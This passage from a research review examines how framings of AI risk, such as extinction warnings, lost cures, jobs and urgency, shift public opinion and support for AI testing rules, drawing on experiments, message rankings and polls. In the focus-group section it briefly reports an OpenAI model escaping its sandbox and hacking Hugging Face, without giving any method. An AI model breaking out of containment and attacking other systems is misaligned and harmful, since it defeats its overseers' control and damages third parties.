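Battiston and colleagues then asked people whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on this share, even though it had increased support for government action the most. The optimistic statement lowered the share by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5.

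The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, which asked for protection from AI, so it would hurt a campaign for precaution. The balanced statement would do such a campaign very little harm, because it mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition.

Only about 3% of the sample later signed on the website. The researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read, so the results show only how willing people said they were to sign. A campaigner who measured only whether people wanted the government to act would have expected the pessimistic statement to gain signatures.

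Battiston and colleagues found little sign of backlash, as the statements mostly weakened people's earlier views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. However, some groups, including people over 65 and people with negative feelings about technology, became more polarised in their choice of petition.

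### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics of harm warnings argue that talk of extinction distracts from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, campaigners might prefer to warn about lost cures for that reason alone.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the US and the rest in the UK. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's extinction risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

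The extinction headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

In the second experiment, people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, the only result that supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so about three or four tests would come out significant by chance even if no message had any effect. After correction for the number of tests, the result just missed the significance threshold (p = .051). In the third experiment, which had 4,800 people, the estimate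 was 0.11 points in the other direction and not significant.

The risk of distracting people from present harms therefore seems a poor reason to avoid warnings about harm. But participants gave these headlines only a few minutes of attention. A newspaper with room for one story about AI, or a committee with time for one bill, might still neglect present harms, which the experiments didn't test.

The article focuses on how people judge the risks, so it doesn't establish that extinction headlines raise support for a testing rule. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Many readers will start out doubting a warning about extinction, which may help explain why Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners to talk about harms closer to people's everyday lives.

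### Making a distant loss feel close

If people ignore dangers that seem remote, a campaigner might tell them that the danger is coming soon. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this approach with 2,440 US adults. Some read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060, while a control group read no forecast (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, 2025).

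Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment. They didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or paying to retrain workers, and the earlier dates generally had no more effect than 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* adds that the shorter timelines barely changed when people expected the job losses to happen. Perhaps participants didn't believe the forecasts, in which case the experiment shows more about the credibility of AI predictions than about the effect of urgency.

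Personal stories can make a risk feel much closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a particular policy. Their first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 American participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. Another group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. The rest used the same system to write an unrelated story, such as one about meeting a celebrity.

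The experiment comes close to testing a message about lost benefits, because participants in the writing exercise imagined missing medical care that a policy would have given them, but it wasn't about the dangers of AI. The exercise made the issue feel closer to their own lives, by 0.80 standard deviations compared with the unrelated story and 0.36 compared with the story about the cure.

The exercise had a much smaller effect on support for science funding. People who imagined losing care were 0.16 standard deviations more supportive than those who read about the cure, a difference that was just statistically significant. They were also 0.10 standard deviations more supportive than those who wrote the unrelated story, but this difference was not significant. With about 330 people per group, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, so this result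 doesn't show that the exercise had no effect. The plausible range for this difference ran from a slight decrease in support to an increase of 0.24.

Taken at face value, these figures also imply that reading about the cure did no better than writing about a celebrity, which would be discouraging for messages that present AI's benefits as gains. However, the figures don't isolate the effect of describing a loss, because the story of delayed care was also personal and people helped to write it.

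Among the 488 people who knew least about science funding, imagining delayed care raised support by 0.21 compared with the unrelated story, while the effect was close to zero for everyone else. People who are new to the idea of independent AI tests may be similarly easy to persuade.

A second experiment, with 894 people, gave much stronger results. This time participants imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations compared with the unrelated story and by 0.54 compared with an expert's account of such an attack. The feeling of closeness increased about as much as in the first experiment, so closeness alone can't explain why attitudes changed so much more.

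One possible reason is that people already rely on satellites for things like navigation, so an attack would feel like losing something they have. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected larger effects because satellite security divides people less than science funding does. They also used more detailed questions in the second experiment, which may have picked up changes that the earlier questions missed. Any of these differences could matter for AI, and the two experiments can't separate their effects.

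### Do the effects last?

Most of these experiments questioned people only right after they had read something. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for government intervention or in support for any particular policy.

This follow-up is the best evidence so far on how long the effects of messages about AI last, and it's discouraging for anyone who hopes to change opinion with a single statement. But only about a quarter of the original participants took part. If the four groups were still about the same size, each had around 750 people, and the follow-up would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. The largest effect on demand for intervention in the original survey was 6.7 points, so the follow-up would probably have missed an effect that had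 faded by half.

Those two months also included an American presidential election and the collapse of the German government. By the end, people reported more interest in the subject, and about 40% had read at least one article or blog post about AI or automation. That reading could have weakened the effect of the invented politician's statements.

Testing for lasting effects is expensive because the number of people needed rises quickly as an effect shrinks. If half of an effect survives, detecting it takes four times as many people, and some participants always drop out before the follow-up. Researchers who can afford only a small sample may learn more by asking one clear question immediately after the message than by following people for months, but campaigners can't use the results to decide how early to start before a vote.

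### The closest tests of the two missing messages

Newer research on AI's benefits has mostly looked at support for the technology. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which people learned that scientists agree about socially beneficial AI.

In that 2026 paper, the messages raised support for AI research indirectly, by making people think better of AI and feel more hopeful about it. This effect could help a lost-benefits warning, but it could help the argument that delaying AI means losing benefits just as much.

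The closest thing to a test of the delay-cost argument is a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters real quotations without naming the speakers. When voters read the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children", 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. A statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the enormous gains from faster scientific progress had more support, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing.

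People may like hearing about scientific progress more than being told they have a duty to speed it up. But Toscano and Stone measured agreement with the quotations, not whether reading them changed anyone's view of regulation. Neither quotation mentions patients dying while they wait, which is probably the most persuasive part of the argument about benefits lost to delay.

Two other projects are relevant mainly for what they leave untested. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults in 2022 and 2023, but the messages were about bias in AI. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a trial registered in June, compares a video about technology replacing workers with one about technology making them more productive, and measures support for AI regulation. Bottan and Preuss have not posted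 results. They planned for 250 people in each main group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations.

There is better evidence on how people choose between safety and innovation, the trade-off behind the delay-cost argument. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

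People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first proposals. If both proposals had the same priority in half the pairs, people chose the safety-first proposal in about 62% of the pairs where the priorities differed. The preference was weaker in India and not statistically significant in China.

Before choosing, everyone read a balanced description of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare. People therefore preferred safety overall even after reading about AI's benefits, though nobody read that safety rules might delay a cure. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others. If legislators resemble them, an argument about lost innovation may persuade legislators more than it persuades the public.

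## Message rankings and before-and-after surveys about AI

Comparing the four sample messages properly would take an experiment with about 22,000 people. Campaigners often use cheaper methods, such as asking people to rank messages or surveying an audience before and after a talk. Some of the most confident advice about AI messages, including the advice to avoid talking about extinction, comes from these methods.

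### Choosing the best and worst of four

Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, ranks messages by asking people to choose the best and worst from a short list, again and again. Suppose someone has to pick the most and least compelling of these invented messages:

- AI could take your job.
- Chatbots could harm your children.
- AI could help terrorists build a weapon.
- AI could wipe out humanity.

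If they pick the message about children as the most compelling and the one about humanity as the least, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons between pairs. Only the order of the messages about jobs and weapons remains unknown. The person then sees another four messages, and so on. The simplest score for each message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

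MaxDiff requires people to choose the most and least compelling messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale many people give high marks to everything. If a message appears 300 times and people choose it as most compelling 120 times and least compelling 45 times, it scores (120 − 45) / 300 = 0.25.

Trippenbach and colleagues used this method in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. The researchers asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

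Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons ranked in the middle, while people tended to pick messages on the other three themes as least compelling. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

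### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, so they dismiss a message that everyone will die. They underestimate exponential growth, so they don't see how quickly AI could become dangerous. And they find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own experience.

The test didn't examine any of these explanations directly. Doing so would have required, for instance, showing some people an extinction message with a personal connection and others the same message without one. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

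The ranking fits the third explanation best, since jobs and children are part of most people's lives. It fits the first less well, because weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they ranked above inequality. In focus groups about children, participants kept bringing up the suicides of two teenagers who had used chatbots. The pooled trials of fear appeals also found that messages mentioning death usually persuade people.

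### What a low rank means

A message can rank last in a MaxDiff survey and still persuade people. In each question, respondents choose one message as most compelling and one as least compelling, so the scores average about zero. Some themes will therefore score below zero even if all 18 messages are persuasive.

To use invented figures, messages about jobs, children and extinction could rank in that order if they raised support for the testing rule by 8, 7 and 6 points. They could also rank in that order if the first raised support by 2 points, the second had no effect and the third lowered it by 2. Researchers would need a control group and a question about the rule to distinguish these cases, and this test had neither. In the randomised experiments, warnings about catastrophe did strengthen belief in the danger, and in the Oxford dissertation they also strengthened support for regulation.

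All six themes were also harms, and no message described cures or wealth that people would never get. The ranking may help someone choose which harm to mention, but it can't show whether a lost-benefits warning would do better than any of them.

People may also misjudge what would move them to act. Although jobs came first, focus group participants rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. In the randomised experiment on AI and jobs, the pessimistic statement didn't make people more willing to sign a petition.

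Trippenbach and colleagues expect that concern about jobs and children will eventually help with larger dangers. They argue that public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory safety testing before release, and that the same tests could catch catastrophic risks. They admit that the anger could instead lead only to age limits on chatbots. Campaigners for mandatory testing would need to know which outcome is more likely, but they can't learn that from a ranking of messages.

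The researchers have a professional interest in campaigning. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. *Spotting advocacy disguised as research* (2025), an article by a trade journalist, describes how the journalist's publication nearly ran a story based on an earlier Seismic report, then dropped it as advocacy. It quotes Seismic describing its work as "media campaigns to raise public awareness around AI security". The researchers' professional interest is a reason to read their recommendations with care, but it doesn't make the ranking wrong. They say that warnings of mortal danger first drew them to the subject, so the poor score for existential risk was not a self-serving result.

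### Compelling arguments and changed minds

A small set of surveys suggests that how compelling people find an argument is a poor guide to whether it changes their beliefs. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a new estimate.

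One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Its introduction presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates, ahead of two genuine arguments.

In the main survey of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, and the average rose by only about 1.3%. With roughly 45 people per argument, the ranking is unreliable. AI Impacts itself calls the work small and scrappy. The decoy was still useful because it showed how much people's answers can change without good reason.

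In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate and seven raised it. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments were responsible, since estimates tended to rise once it removed them, although different people took part in each round. If so, an opponent's reply could leave people less worried about AI than they were before they read the warning.

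### An evening at Harvard

A live event produced a larger change. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a very stark warning of harm. Nate Soares, one of its two authors, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections and alternative views for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

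About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Most of them worked outside universities or had retired, and only four were undergraduates. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

People chose their estimates from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The median rose by one range, from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. People who had heard less about the subject changed their answers more.

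| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | 12 higher |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | 10 higher |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | 3 higher |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | 4 lower |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | 6 higher |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing before. The drop among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people whose views had changed may have decided they hadn't known much beforehand.

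Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. These results don't suggest that the talk made people fatalistic, but the survey had no questions about fatalism or any particular law.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they were already very worried when they arrived. People put off by discussion of extinction would probably have stayed home. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the results would not show it.

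Without a control group, it's also hard to know how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just spent an hour with the speaker, or because they were answering the same question twice. Kestin and Soares, who had both been on stage, acknowledge that social pressure is possible. A fairer test would randomly assign some of the people who signed up for the talk to answer both surveys before it.

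I would expect newcomers to be easier to persuade than experts in most settings, so the pattern in the table is plausible. 

### When people doubt the cures

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 hint at how people might respond to a lost-benefits warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down to rate each part of a message as they hear it.

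The message in favour of AI safety began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered catastrophic risks, and ended with six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems. In the first round, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Expert opinion had been the least effective argument in the AI Impacts surveys.

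Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident, which it reports was much more persuasive. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The script had changed in other ways too, so the incident may not explain all of the gain in persuasiveness. The summary doesn't include scores or the number of participants.

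Participants supported the six policies in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people may not need to believe in the catastrophe to support the testing rule.

Engagious also tested an opposing script that praised AI. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about rapid improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Such disbelief could weaken both the lost-benefits warning and the delay-cost argument. A modest claim about one disease might be easier to believe than a promise of much longer lives, but Engagious didn't report testing one.

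Who makes the promise could also matter. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,716 Americans in which 36% trusted leaders in government and technology who said that AI would create economic productivity that benefits everyone, and 56% distrusted them. Of the anonymous quotations that Toscano and Stone showed to voters, the most popular was Pope Leo's call for AI builders to exercise moral discernment, with which 60% agreed. It scored well above both Altman's optimism about science and a senator's attack on AI as a threat to working people (44%), though it is also harder to disagree with.

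Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 political videos in experiments and found that those with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Its sample video warns of mass unemployment and promises guaranteed jobs, health care and housing. Such a video could greatly increase support for a candidate without increasing support for AI safety tests.

### Presenting AI as manageable

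The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, advises campaigners to avoid making AI sound unstoppable. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (2026), the institute's head, Nat Kendall-Taylor, criticises a senator for comparing the Senate to a glacier and AI's risks to a rushing stream, because people have no reason to try to stop AI if nothing can. Kendall-Taylor recommends explaining that people make AI products, that the makers and their data have biases, and that lawmakers can control this industry as they do others.

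Kendall-Taylor thinks both utopian and apocalyptic stories about AI have this problem. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) likewise tells campaigners not to present harm as inevitable. It says that distinguishing AI from human intelligence reduces fatalism and fear.

The research supports this advice less strongly than its tone suggests. The evidence on fear comes mainly from interviews and six focus groups with a total of 36 people. According to FrameWorks Institute, participants who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they heard that it isn't conscious. The survey experiments had control groups, but none compared a message that AI is unstoppable with one that people can control it. The closest result was that explaining how people design, test and use AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% in one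 version and 6% in another.

One of those experiments, with 2,931 people, came close to comparing a hopeful message with one about harm. Some participants read about a better future in which AI improves life for everyone, others read that companies now put profit above the public interest, and others read both. FrameWorks Institute measured support for regulation and people's confidence that society could reduce bias in AI, but the graphs published with its recommendations show only what people understood about AI. If the 12 message groups and the control group were equal in size, each had about 225 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

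The institute also has a different goal from people who warn about catastrophe. It wants the public to pay attention to bias and injustice, and counts it as progress when fears of a takeover fade. A campaigner who thinks those fears are justified would give up part of the case for testing by taking the same approach. The reassurance isn't very sound either, since a system doesn't need to be conscious to break out of a sandbox.

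Kendall-Taylor and Engagious draw different lessons from the Hugging Face incident. Kendall-Taylor complains that policymakers talked about the agents like characters from *Terminator 2*, which leads people to think about punishing rogue machines instead of regulating companies. Engagious acknowledged the resemblance to Hollywood in its script, and participants still took the danger more seriously, even though they brought up films themselves. A campaigner could follow both: "A company's AI broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. Congress can require independent tests before the next release." This message describes a real event, makes a company responsible and offers a remedy, but nobody has yet tested it against a warning about lost cures.

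## Polls on what people hope for and fear from AI

A warning about lost benefits can work only if its audience expects AI to bring benefits and, ideally, already counts on them. Polls give a rough idea of how large that audience is. In the US, curing disease is the most popular hope for AI, but more people expect harm from AI than good.

### Hoping for a cure and expecting one

Anthropic gave 51,993 Americans a list of 17 hopes for AI and asked them to pick their top three. Curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's came first with 48%, compared with 36% for helping people with disabilities, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). The sample lost-benefits warning names the same two diseases, so it appeals to the hope that respondents chose most often. The most common fear was losing jobs, which worried 64%.

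People who pick a hope from a list don't necessarily expect it to come true. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at Anthropic, which ran the survey. The 39% is only a rough guide to how many people expect AI to produce a cure, since the discovery needn't be medical and a cure could come after 2030. But the gap should worry anyone who writes messages about AI and spends the day with people who work on it, because they may take for granted a future that most of their readers don't expect soon.

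Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, which was equally true of the public and the staff. So a campaigner who convinces voters that AI is powerful enough to cure Alzheimer's may also convince them that it could take their jobs.

People are fairly optimistic about AI in medicine. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 59% of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm for medical advances, while 54% expected more harm than good in education. By March 2026, opinion was divided on AI in health care (Quinnipiac University, 2026), but health care is a broader subject than medical advances, so the two results may not be comparable.

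Many people also doubt that they will share in the gains. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an October survey of more than 7,300 adults who, on the whole, expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% thought AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use for scientific and medical advances, but 78% thought they were trying to replace workers and the same share thought they wanted more power for themselves. Some people must have held all three views, and they may see a lost cure as a company's loss rather than their own.

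People who doubt that AI's economic gains will benefit everyone also tend to be more pessimistic about its effects on society. According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 55% of those who expected the gains to benefit everyone were optimistic about AI's effects on society, while 69% of those who didn't were pessimistic.

### How the wording changes the answer

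The share of Americans with a positive view of AI is 9% in one poll and 35% in another. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that more people had a negative view than a positive one in all of them. The size of the gap depended heavily on the question, especially on whether it offered a middle answer.

Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. YouGov, which polls for the Economist and CBS News, relies on people who sign up, so its figures deserve a little more caution.

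Three other pollsters asked a similar question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, costs or drawbacks. They were NBC News (reported by The Washington Times, 2026), Verasight (*No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks*, 2026) and YouGov (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The table compares their results with Pew's and with two polls that asked about good and harm, by Gallup (2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026).

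| Poll | Question | Positive | Negative | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | More excited or more concerned? | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | More good or more harm, or equal amounts? | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | More good or more harm in daily life? | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Do the benefits outweigh the costs? | 34% | 57% | 9% |
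| Verasight, May 2026 | Agree that the benefits outweigh the risks? | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Do the benefits or the drawbacks outweigh the other, or are they equal? | 25% | 36% | 39% |

Gallup and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question, but Gallup let people answer that the good and the harm were equal. In Quinnipiac's poll, which didn't offer that answer, the positive share was 25 points higher and the negative share 16 points higher. If the two samples are comparable, about half of Gallup's middle group would lean towards AI if they had to choose, and just under a third would lean against it. A campaigner who saw only Gallup's 9% positive share would badly underestimate the audience for a message about benefits.

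The middle answer doesn't always lower the positive share, though. Verasight and NBC found almost the same positive share, but Verasight's negative share was 20 points lower. Verasight asked people whether they agreed with a favourable statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. NBC questioned registered voters instead of all adults, and people may interpret "costs" differently from "risks".

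Trends in poll results are more reliable than levels, provided the question stays the same. When Pew first asked about excitement and concern in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and the ratio is now more than five to one. Gallup found that the share expecting more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. The audience for warnings about lost benefits therefore seems to be shrinking, while more people agree with warnings about harm.

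Those worries now include extinction. In a September Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 38% were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned. The wording matters here too, because people are more likely to express concern when a question raises a danger and asks how concerned they are. The poll doesn't show that they think about extinction day to day, and of the harms on Anthropic's long list, job losses worried people most.

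### Support for slowing down

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The corresponding figures in a May poll by YouGov (2026) were 71% and 2%. The two organisations recruit people differently, so the gap doesn't show that opinion softened over the summer.

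CBS News also polled people in September. Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to the headline of *Will AI harm humans?* They were optimistic about scientific advances, though pessimism outweighed optimism overall. A warning about lost benefits fits these views fairly well, because it is an argument for pursuing AI's benefits carefully.

Support for regulation is at least as broad. Quinnipiac University found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reported an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which majorities across party lines agreed.

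The closest match to the sample testing rule comes from a poll of 2,000 adults, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). About three-quarters wanted regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. The institute campaigns for such rules, and its questions described superhuman AI before asking about it, which may have raised support. Extinction was among the highest-rated reasons not to develop advanced AI, although messages about extinction came last in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues. Apparently, people can consider something an excellent reason for caution without finding it the most compelling appeal to act.

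AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People could rate both goals highly, so they weren't choosing between them. Still, a campaigner who talks about innovation instead of control is switching to a less popular goal.

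People do not necessarily expect to get what they want. Around half of those in the Future of Life Institute poll thought advanced AI would arrive quickly with minimal safeguards, and about 4 in 10 in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota who feared for his job and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He already wants control over AI. A warning about lost cures gives him another reason to want it, but he needs a reason to think that a law would work.

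### Do people who expect benefits want fewer rules?

People who expect great things from AI would be the best audience for a warning about lost benefits, but if they oppose regulation, they would also be the hardest to persuade. The most detailed evidence comes from Germany. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews from June 2023 with 1,506 people, 90% of whom wanted legal requirements for AI.

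They used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers help to predict which others. To measure how much one answer, X, tells us about another, Y, they calculated

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

The numerator is how much the average of Y varies between people who gave different answers to X, and the denominator is how much Y varies in total. If S is zero, the average of Y is the same for every answer to X.

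Believing that AI will make life easier accounted for 49.6% of the variation in whether people saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both, but 0.0% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Believing that AI will bring major benefits in health care also accounted for 0.0% of the variation in that support, while people's view of the EU's planned AI law accounted for 32.9%.

It is easy to read too much into these zeros. With 90% in favour, there was little disagreement to explain, and fear that AI would become uncontrollable scored only 0.4%. The paper's tables show in more detail how believers in AI's benefits viewed the EU law, and how many people with each view wanted legal requirements.

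| View of the EU law | Strongly agree that AI will make life easier | Strongly disagree | Support for legal requirements among people with this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 26% | 39% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 53% | 43% | 92% |
| Too strict | 13% | 10% | 73% |
| Don't know | 8% | 8% | 88% |

Multiplying each share of the strongest believers by the support in the last column gives

0.26 × 93% + 0.53 × 92% + 0.13 × 73% + 0.08 × 88% ≈ 90%.

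The same calculation for the strongest disbelievers also gives about 90%. The calculation assumes that expecting benefits is linked to wanting legal requirements only through opinions of the EU law, which is roughly how the network connects them.

People who expected benefits from AI were just as likely as others to want rules, but less likely to want stricter ones. A yes-or-no question about legal requirements doesn't capture that difference. With the AI testing rule, people who expect benefits might accept tests in principle but object to a three-month delay, so an opponent would focus on the delay.

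Cremaschi and colleagues caution that a survey taken at one time can't show what causes what. People who trust their government might both expect good things from AI and think the government's rules are adequate. If so, changing their hopes for AI would not change their views on regulation. The survey also covers only one country and was conducted before the EU law took effect.

In the Future of Life Institute's American poll, people who knew more about AI tended to see both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. This also suggests that people can be hopeful about AI and still support precaution. But the finding is about knowledge of AI, and people who follow the subject closely may differ from others in many ways.

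### Where the believers are

People who use AI often are much more hopeful about it than other people. In early 2025, YouGov found that 56% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected a positive effect on society and 17% a negative one. Among everyone else, 19% expected a positive effect and 50% a negative one. There is a similar gap by income. In Quinnipiac University's 2025 poll, 60% of people in households earning more than $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% of those in households earning less than $50,000.

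International surveys by the polling company Ipsos have generally found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A warning about lost benefits would therefore probably persuade more people in Asia and Latin America. The American evidence on messages comes from a country where relatively few people are excited about AI, so a message that fails there might do better elsewhere. The delay-cost argument might also do better outside the United States, since Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker preference for safety in India and China.

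A warning about lost benefits has to reach people who believe in AI's benefits and can imagine losing them. Frequent users and the wealthy may not be worried enough. Republicans are also less worried than Democrats. In September, 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

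Young adults look like a more promising audience for framing AI risk around lost benefits. In the May YouGov poll, they were more likely than older people to think AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, and also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that Claude users interviewed in 159 countries also tended to feel both hope and alarm. Those users chose to take part, so the findings can't be generalized to the public.

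Polls that record only hopes and fears can identify an audience for the lost-benefits warning, but they can't show how it would change that audience's views. A 25-year-old who hopes for a cure and fears losing a job might read the warning and want AI tested first, or might want the cure sooner. The same person might also have favoured testing before reading it.

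## Evidence from policymakers

Describing a choice as a gain or a loss sways elected politicians about as much as it sways voters. But no published experiment appears to have tested a lost-benefits warning about AI on legislators. Most of the evidence on officials comes from studies that used hypothetical diseases, health budgets and emails, and from the notes of people who lobby for AI regulation.

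### Politicians and the disease problem

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested whether a change of wording affects the choices of serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Of these politicians, 154 answered a version of the disease problem in 2014, choosing between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Representative samples of citizens did the same online. The figures are in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

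| Group | Chose the gamble when the options described gains | Chose the gamble when the options described losses |
|---|---|---|
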